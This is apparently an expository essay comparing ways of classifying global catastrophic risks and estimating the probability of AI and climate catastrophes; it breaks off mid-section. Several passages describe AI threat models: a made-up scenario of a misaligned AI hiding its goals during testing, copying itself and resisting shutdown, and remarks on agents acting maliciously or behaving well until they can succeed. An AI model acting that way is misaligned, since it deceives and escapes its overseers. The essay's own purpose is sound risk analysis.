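*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) breaks each scenario into three components. The first is the critical system that fails, meaning one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The second is the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the third is the failure to prevent or limit the damage. In the case of an asteroid, the food system fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

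The critical systems range from basic physical and biogeochemical ones, through cells, organs and organisms, to ecosystems and technologies such as health care and power supply. Failures spread through natural systems such as air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, relationships between people, institutions, or the world beyond any single institution. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

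This level of detail shows where hazards overlap. For example, ways of producing food without sunlight might help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war. The scheme also shows which specialists to consult, and unfamiliar combinations of components might reveal scenarios nobody has thought of. Avin and colleagues add that a remedy for several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

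The main difficulty is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but left out failed prevention because it would have split every scenario into many more. For example, a pandemic that starts with poor monitoring of animal diseases would need a separate entry from one that starts with a laboratory accident. The scenarios include weaponized AI, ecosystem collapse and the sudden end of a geoengineering program, but not an AI system that takes over by itself or global warming as such.

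#### Prevention, response and resilience

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg published a simpler model in 2020, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They treat extinction as the failure of three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is then a product:

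P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global, if it starts) × P(everyone dies, if it becomes global)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting this century, a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. The probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so the easiest improvement may be to a neglected layer of defence. Hazards are most dangerous when all three layers of defence against them are weak.

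In *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms*, Aird calls this model probably the most useful on the list. It takes only three questions to apply, and each answer refers to something people can work on.

The model works best when the layers are fairly separate and the catastrophe has a clear beginning. Climate change has no clear beginning because the damage is already under way and is gradually getting worse, so an analyst has to choose a starting point, such as the simultaneous failure of several major harvests. With AI, a single capable system might defeat all the layers, since it could hide from its developers, resist attempts to shut it down and then pursue the survivors. The formula would still be correct, but the second and third probabilities would be close to 1, so reducing the risk would depend almost entirely on prevention. The model covers only extinction.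 Stockpiles and shelters could keep people alive under a permanent dictatorship but would not help end it.

#### Amplification and latent risk

In 2025, Arnscheidt and colleagues proposed a framework that combines hazards with the study of systemic risk. Sundaram and Mani report that it has four elements: hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification occurs when a hazard and a vulnerability combine to produce more harm. For example, if a poor harvest leads one government to ban grain exports, other governments may copy the ban, making the shortage in importing countries much larger than the harvest alone would have caused.

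Latent risk comes from something that exists today but becomes dangerous only if the world changes in a certain way. For example, a geoengineering program that reflected sunlight might keep the planet cool for decades, but if a war stopped it, the warming it had masked would return quickly. The loss of easily mined coal, which Bostrom mentioned as an obstacle to rebuilding, is another example. It matters little while industry is running but could greatly hinder survivors who had to start again.

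The framework adds to the three layers of defense by including latent risks, which could turn a survivable catastrophe into an unrecoverable one. But its breadth makes it hard to use for sorting risks. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that all four elements emerge largely from the global system, as does almost every risk in this literature apart from asteroids and volcanoes. An analyst could use the framework to find connections that other schemes miss, but would struggle to use it to decide which risk is larger.

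### By speed

Most discussions of AI as an existential risk concern a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs for its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

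Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilization alone. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer trust any source of information enough to coordinate a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

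The two kinds differ in cause as well as speed. A decisive catastrophe starts with one system that can reach nearly everything and faces no effective opposition. An accumulative one involves many AI systems that each affect only part of society, and the harm grows because the parts depend on each other. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly. In this respect, an accumulative AI catastrophe would be more like climate change than like an AI takeover.

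One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that this would take much better monitoring, and proposes computer simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, the scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not how probable it is.

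The distinction still has practical value. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI development similar to the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. A government might need both, because years of smaller disruptions could weaken the institutions that would have to stop a takeover.

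Speed is only one of several properties that could matter, and describing a risk by several of them gives more information than a single label does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and describes six AI risks along seven dimensions. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system fails at its task or succeeds at something dangerous, and whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting ones.

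Chin observes that existing categories of catastrophic AI risk seem fairly subjective, but the new ratings are somewhat subjective too. For example, Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, even though most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in the attack.

### By incentive

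The same technology can be dangerous for different reasons, depending on who has a motive to misuse it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that makes it easy to cause extremely widespread harm and for which there is no feasible, effective defense. Nuclear weapons could have been one if they hadn't required rare and expensive materials.

Bostrom developed this into a typology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He assumes a world much like the present one, in which governments can't police everyone, no authority can enforce global agreements, and people have many different motives. Civilization might then be vulnerable in four ways:

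- **Easy nukes:** a weapon of mass destruction is so easy to make that a few malicious individuals are enough to cause devastation.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful states have the means to cause devastation and an incentive to use them before a rival does.
- **Worse global warming:** a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom based this type on real climate change, but imagined an atmosphere that warms much more for the same emissions.
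- **Surprising strangelets:** a technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the devastation by accident. The name refers to hypothetical particles that some people feared an accelerator might create.

Classifying risks by the incentives behind them makes it easier to identify a remedy. Better information would help with a hidden danger but might do nothing about risks like emissions, where people may know about the harm and still gain by contributing to it. They need an agreement that changes what each of them has to gain.

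Bostrom's remedy, much stronger surveillance and global governance, is more controversial. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, calls the hypothesis "a wet blanket thrown over Enlightenment values", meaning political liberty and technological progress. The remedy could also cause an existential catastrophe, because a state powerful enough to prevent every black ball could become the kind of repressive world government that Bostrom included in his 2002 list of shrieks.

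AI can fit more than one of the four types. If a developer builds a dangerous system without realizing it, the case resembles the strangelets. If several developers know the danger but continue because each expects the others to, the case is closer to global warming, although with far fewer participants. If AI helps an individual make a weapon, it is a case of easy nukes.

### Two scenarios in every scheme

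Two invented scenarios show where the schemes agree. In the first, a company trains a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The AI hides those goals during testing. After its release it copies itself to other computers, acquires money and influence, and within months controls so many factories, power stations and weapons that nobody can switch it off. It has no use for people, and they all die as it takes the land and energy they need.

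In the second scenario, climate change causes the famine that kills 15% of humanity in the earlier comparison of definitions. Decades of emissions bring heat and drought, and harvests fail in several grain-exporting regions two years in a row. Governments ban exports, prices soar, and importing countries run out of food. Some states collapse, but the survivors eventually rebuild.

| Scheme | AI takeover | Climate and food crisis | Same group? | What it suggests doing |
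|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002 | Bang | Endurable, or a crunch if nobody can rebuild | No | Prevent the takeover; protect the means of rebuilding |
| Bostrom 2013 | Flawed realization if the machines reach technological maturity | No class, or permanent stagnation if nobody can rebuild | No | Find out what could prevent recovery |
| Ord | Extinction | No class, or unrecoverable collapse | No | Give most weight to outcomes that nobody can reverse |
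| Natural or human-made; exogenous or endogenous | Human-made and endogenous | Human-made and endogenous | Yes | Act at the source |
| Liu, Lauta and Maas | Extreme hazard | Serious hazard and high vulnerability | Partly | Keep the AI hazard from arising; make food supplies less fragile |
| Avin and colleagues | Power, communications and food fail; digital networks spread the failure; testing and regulation fall short | Food fails; the atmosphere and trade spread the failure; international cooperation falls short | Partly | Protect the systems that fail in both |
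| Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg | Prevention is the main defense | All three layers can help | No | Concentrate on prevention for AI; use every layer for climate |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Dependence on connected computers amplifies the harm | Export bans amplify the harm | Yes | Weaken the connections that magnify a shock |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive | Accumulative, by analogy | No | Control advanced AI centrally; monitor food and climate across many sectors |
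| Bostrom's vulnerable world | Hidden danger, or a race between developers | Many small contributions | Only if developers are racing | Test before release; make agreements that change incentives |

The outcome schemes separate the scenarios most sharply, because everyone dies in the AI scenario and most people survive in the climate one. An analyst who used only these schemes would probably focus entirely on AI. Sorting by origin groups the two together, but also with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the match means little. The similarity in incentives is more informative. An AI company that cuts back on testing to keep up with competitors and a country that burns coal to keep its industry competitive both gain individually while everyone shares the risk. People who have negotiated climate agreements may therefore know something useful about negotiating AI agreements, even though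 the hazards are physically very different.

The pathway schemes lead to the most specific advice, much of which differs between the climate and AI scenarios. Food reserves and more varied sources of grain would save many lives in the climate scenario but would help very little if an AI system took the farmland. In the AI scenario, almost every useful measure has to come before the system escapes, such as better tests for hidden goals or a decision not to build it.

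Small changes to either story would alter these entries. If AI harmed society gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, both cases would be in the same speed group, and backup power and food reserves would then help against both. If the famine led to a nuclear war from which nobody could rebuild, the climate case would become existential under all three outcome schemes. The entries therefore describe specific scenarios, because "AI" and "climate change" are each too broad to have a single place in most of these schemes. Probability estimates have the same problem, since a single figure for AI risk could refer to a sudden takeover, a gradual collapse or both.

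## Estimating the risk from AI

A fire insurer can start from a base rate, the share of similar houses that burned down in past years. An AI catastrophe has no base rate, because AI has never killed 10% of humanity or permanently taken control of the world. A record of existential catastrophes could never build up. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could not learn from such a catastrophe and do better next time.

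Baum's formula for events that have never happened, P = 1 / (3n), is not much help here. Suppose capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have existed for three years. Then n = 3 and P = 1/9, or about 11% a year, which mostly reflects how short the record is. The risk also isn't constant, since each year's agents can do much more than the last year's.

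*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a deeper problem with the most capable AI systems is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and we can't assign a probability to a harm we haven't identified. With a new drug, a regulator may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases.

Every estimate of AI risk therefore depends heavily on somebody's judgment. The methods differ in whose judgment they rely on and in how much of the reasoning a critic can inspect.

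### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest published survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the fall of 2023, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered questions about the technology's future. Different groups of them estimated the probability of three similar events:

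| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the results suggest that the wording affected the answers.

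Individual answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. Some very high answers raise the mean to three times the median. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the estimate an analyst gets by treating every respondent as equally likely to be right.

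Other answers give reason to doubt the respondents' forecasting. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems. AI did both within about three years. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician skeptical of AI doom, cites an October 2026 *Le Monde* headline about OpenAI's results and quotes a complaint that the company had "annihilated my field of research".

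Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI but have no special skill in forecasting. They also cite a study in which college graduates' median estimate of the risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question came with examples of other low-probability events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers because they are used to working with numbers.

Only 15% of the researchers who received the AI Impacts survey answered it, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection, in which the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question beforehand and gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the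 basic concepts of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have not considered the arguments.

The 2023 survey is now old, given how much AI has changed since. In July 2025, Katja Grace commented on the forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark in late 2026.

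Kauk was one of them, and put the first question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Adding these answers to the human surveys would probably count the same opinions twice.

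### Forecasting tournaments and panels

One way to improve on a survey is to include people who have forecast well before. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were either experts on a relevant danger or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They also tried to persuade each other.

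Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, first assuming slow progress and then rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

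The tournament used the same threshold, so the median forecasts are fairly comparable:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 superforecasters gave nearly the same long-run figures that the 2026 experts gave for slow AI progress, and the 2022 domain experts gave nearly the same figures that the 2026 experts gave for rapid progress. This suggests that the two 2022 groups may have disagreed partly about how fast AI would improve. The match doesn't prove this, because different people answered in 2026 and the 2022 groups also differed in other ways. For instance, 42% of the domain experts had attended effective altruist meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

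Domain experts predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

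The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't settle whose risk estimate to trust. A person can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether capable systems will turn against their developers.

Forecasters have also remained far apart after discussing the risk with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%.

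To get one number from the 2026 panel, an analyst has to decide how likely each scenario is. For example, giving slow and rapid progress equal weight yields 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% by 2100. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% reliability. This was already close to the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Progress since then makes the slow scenario harder to defend, so the estimate should probably be above 6%.

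The panelists who expected higher risk from rapid progress reasoned that governments and society would have less time to adapt. Others thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, would happen by 2050.

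#### A much lower threshold

Some alarming figures describe events that are far from existential. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

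Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An AI accident could meet the financial threshold and still cost less than Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion. The 10% threshold requires 830 million deaths, which helps explain why the 2026 panel estimated only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, since one event could cause several of these harms.

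### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Breaking the risk into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He calls an AI system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

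He estimated the probability that each of six premises would come true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones did. The table shows his figures, followed by two recalculations for readers who think progress since 2021 has settled the early premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | First premise certain | First two certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 100% | 100% |
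| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
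| **Product** | **5.1%** | **7.9%** | **9.9%** |

The first premise now looks close to certain, because AI systems produce research-level mathematics and can plan and carry out long tasks. The 2026 panel's estimate is lower, but it uses a more demanding definition than Carlsmith's. The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, and a system could be extraordinarily good at hacking without being able to do every office job. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 75% chance of its arriving by 2065, which together imply about 60% by 2065.

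The second premise is also easier to accept now that companies compete to sell agents. Carlsmith's main doubt was that specialized tools might perform most tasks instead of agents.

Even so, capability progress has only doubled the estimate. Most of the remaining doubt is about the middle premises, which concern whether developers can make systems safe and whether people would stop the failures in time. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because of how long people would have to solve the problem, writing that "50 years is a long time". If the dangerous systems arrive much sooner, that figure should probably rise, and 9.9% would be too low.

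Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% in May 2022. His sensitivity tests had produced values from about 1% to about 40%, so the original figure was imprecise.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead in ways that a wide range doesn't capture. People rarely assign very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the product. They may also fail to imagine the later steps properly. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world would be in serious trouble, and 40% for the next step might look too low. Catastrophe could also follow another route, for example if people released a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith lists these problems and therefore treats the product as a lower bound. But he also worries that the estimate could be too high, because very specific visions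 of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

### Scenario studies

Carlsmith's fifth premise covers many different events, and a single percentage gives little information about how they could happen. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, examined the most extreme case, in which AI kills everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would try. They looked at how it might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

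The team first hypothesized that humans are too numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer does not think AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

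This is some evidence against a quick extinction, but weaker evidence against an existential catastrophe, because an AI system that had permanently taken control would not need to kill everyone, or could do so slowly. The researchers could also assess only the methods they thought of, and an AI system much better at biology might find others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers more outcomes than RAND did, treating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints. In a typical sequence, an AI system causes harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. A gradual transfer of decisions to AI could instead lead to permanent disempowerment without an initial disaster.

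They deliberately give no overall probability, which avoids false precision but leaves an analyst without a number to use in an expected value calculation. The sequence is more useful for finding places to intervene, since blocking any essential step stops that path, though others may remain open.

Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government described a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive, and insurers estimated their losses.

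The underlying model adds up the losses from all the catastrophes that occur by time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the damage from one of them. In the simplest version, the average loss per year is the number of events per year multiplied by the average damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-driven cyberattacks cost $500 billion once every 50 years. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. Then a scenario writer thinks of a new kind of failure, and the underwriters judge that it would happen once in 200 years and cost $20 trillion. This failure adds $100 billion a year to the expected loss, so the original estimate was too low by a factor of 11.

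Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not imagined. An analyst who relies on history uses only the observed ones. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group, but nobody can tell how many remain. Underwriters also have no claims data to check their figures against for events that have never happened. Keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent at least makes it less likely that a writer's enthusiasm for a story will inflate its estimated probability.

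### What the behavior of AI agents adds

In 2026, some AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compares them to the rogue agents in catastrophe scenarios. Estimates of AI risk can now draw on such cases as well as opinion. The cases show that AI systems can behave harmfully even when their developers did not want them to, which makes Carlsmith's third premise more plausible.

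Suppose you start from his 40% for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, and think the observed behavior is twice as likely if that premise is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%. If the first two premises are certain, the overall risk rises from 9.9% to 14.1%.

However, visible failures can make people safer. Carlsmith expected "warning shots" to lead to recalls, regulation and international agreements. If the response to these incidents cut the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, the overall risk would fall back to 9.8%. Evidence that alignment is harder than expected can therefore leave the total risk almost unchanged, depending on how governments and companies respond.

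The incidents cannot show that an AI system could take over the world. Breaking a rule or entering a computer system is an early step in the sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, and people have so far contained the damage. Estimating a rate from the incidents is also difficult, because some occur in tests meant to provoke bad behavior and others may go unnoticed. A year without incidents would not be very reassuring either, because a capable system with long-term goals might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding.

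### Current judgments

Several prominent researchers now give high estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects some of them, including one from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who also said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The figures refer to different periods and conditions:

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
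|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, no period given | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction caused by AI | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Axios |
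| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |

Williams's figure is conditional, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects governments to act. People who talk to reporters about extinction are not a representative sample of researchers. Many of them have also read each other's arguments, so six similar estimates from them would be weaker evidence than six independent ones.

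Skeptics give several reasons for low estimates. Field found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If AI remains a tool, most of the steps in Carlsmith's chain would not happen. LeCun holds that people won't build unfriendly AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates his position with probabilities that multiply to less than 0.01%, though the numbers are not LeCun's own. His position was easier to hold before AI agents began behaving in ways their developers did not want, but a skeptic can reply that developers find and fix such faults in every technology.

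Other critics point to the limits of present systems. According to Axios, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that these systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That is a good reason to doubt a takeover this year, but it is much weaker evidence about the systems of 2030, especially since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Critics also object that stated probabilities of doom are only gut feelings. This is largely true of individual estimates, including estimates of zero.

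The most useful estimates for a comparison with climate change state both a threshold and a date. The 2026 panel estimates a 2% to 10% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, depending on the speed of progress. The updated version of Carlsmith's chain gives about a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control by 2070. Reasonable people could defend figures several times higher, or well below 1%, so an analyst should test whether the ranking changes across that range.

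## Estimating the catastrophic risk from climate change

The early steps in the causal chain are easier to estimate for climate change than for AI, but the last steps are about as hard. Scientists have measured emissions and temperatures for decades and understand the physics that connects them. For a catastrophe to follow, the warming would also have to damage food supplies, cities and economies; societies would have to respond badly; and those that broke down would have to fail to recover. The evidence gets weaker with each step and is weakest for the last two, which determine whether the outcome is existential.

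### Emissions

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the UN Environment Programme summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The figure could be wrong by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so the drop of 0.1 billion tonnes from 2024 may not be real. The longer trend is clearer, with growth slowing from about 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year over the past decade.

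Very high emissions have become less likely. The policies governments had when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 would have led to just under 4 °C of warming (Tandon and Keating 2025, *UNEP*), and current policies point to less than 3 °C. Cheap renewable energy is part of the reason. The cost of solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while none of nearly 3,000 model projections had it falling by more than 6% a year, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

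Kemp (2023) agrees in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that RCP8.5, the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, is increasingly unlikely. But Kemp also cites a study of long-run economic growth that implied a more than 35% chance of emissions exceeding even RCP8.5. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a decade of slowing growth. Still, the solar projections show how badly experts can misjudge energy over just ten years, and over the rest of the century they could instead underestimate emissions.

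### Warming

The latest projections for warming under current policies are close together. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7 °C by 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. UNEP's October 2026 estimate is 2.8 °C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 1.9 °C if they also keep every longer-term promise they have announced.

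UNEP's number may not be a central estimate. Tandon and Keating explain that the 2.8 °C in its 2025 report was the level that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. If the 2026 report follows the same convention, its central estimate is below 2.8 °C.

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, considers 2.5 to 4 °C likely and 2 to 5 °C very likely. A simple formula turns sensitivity into warming:

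ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here ΔT is the eventual warming, S is the sensitivity, C is the carbon dioxide concentration and C₀ is its pre-industrial value, 278 parts per million. At 700 parts per million, which a medium-to-high emissions scenario would reach, C / C₀ is about 2.5, or 1.33 doublings. A sensitivity of 3 °C gives 4 °C of warming, and 4.5 °C gives 6 °C.

Kemp cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that a concentration of 700 parts per million would give a 10% chance of more than 6 °C of warming by the end of the century. By the formula, warming would exceed 6 °C at that concentration if S exceeds 4.5 °C. Kemp puts the chance of such a high S at 18%, but the IPCC's ranges leave at most about 17% for values above 4 °C and 5% for values above 5 °C, if the excluded probability splits evenly between high and low values. Something near 10% therefore seems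 more reasonable for 4.5 °C. The chance of passing 6 °C by 2100 would be lower, because the formula gives the warming after the oceans have finished warming, which takes centuries.

Halstead estimated that warming under current policies has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 3.5 °C by 2100 and a chance "likely well below 1%" of exceeding 6 °C. Hotter outcomes require burning much more fossil fuel. *Climate change*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, estimates that burning all the recoverable fossil fuels would bring a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9 °C of warming by 2100.

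Feedbacks could add to this warming, because higher temperatures can release more greenhouse gas or change how much sunlight the planet reflects. Thawing permafrost might add about 1 °C in a world that was already 6 °C warmer. In one simple model, the low clouds that shade large parts of the ocean break up at about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8 °C. Many scientists consider the model too crude to trust, but there is no consensus. 80,000 Hours treats about 13 °C as the most warming that could plausibly happen too quickly for people to adapt. A runaway greenhouse effect that boiled the oceans is even less likely, and the IPCC gave it virtually no chance in 2009.

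### Why a small chance of extreme warming matters

Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so unlikely temperatures can contribute more to the expected damage than likely ones. The table uses probabilities close to Halstead's and invented death tolls:

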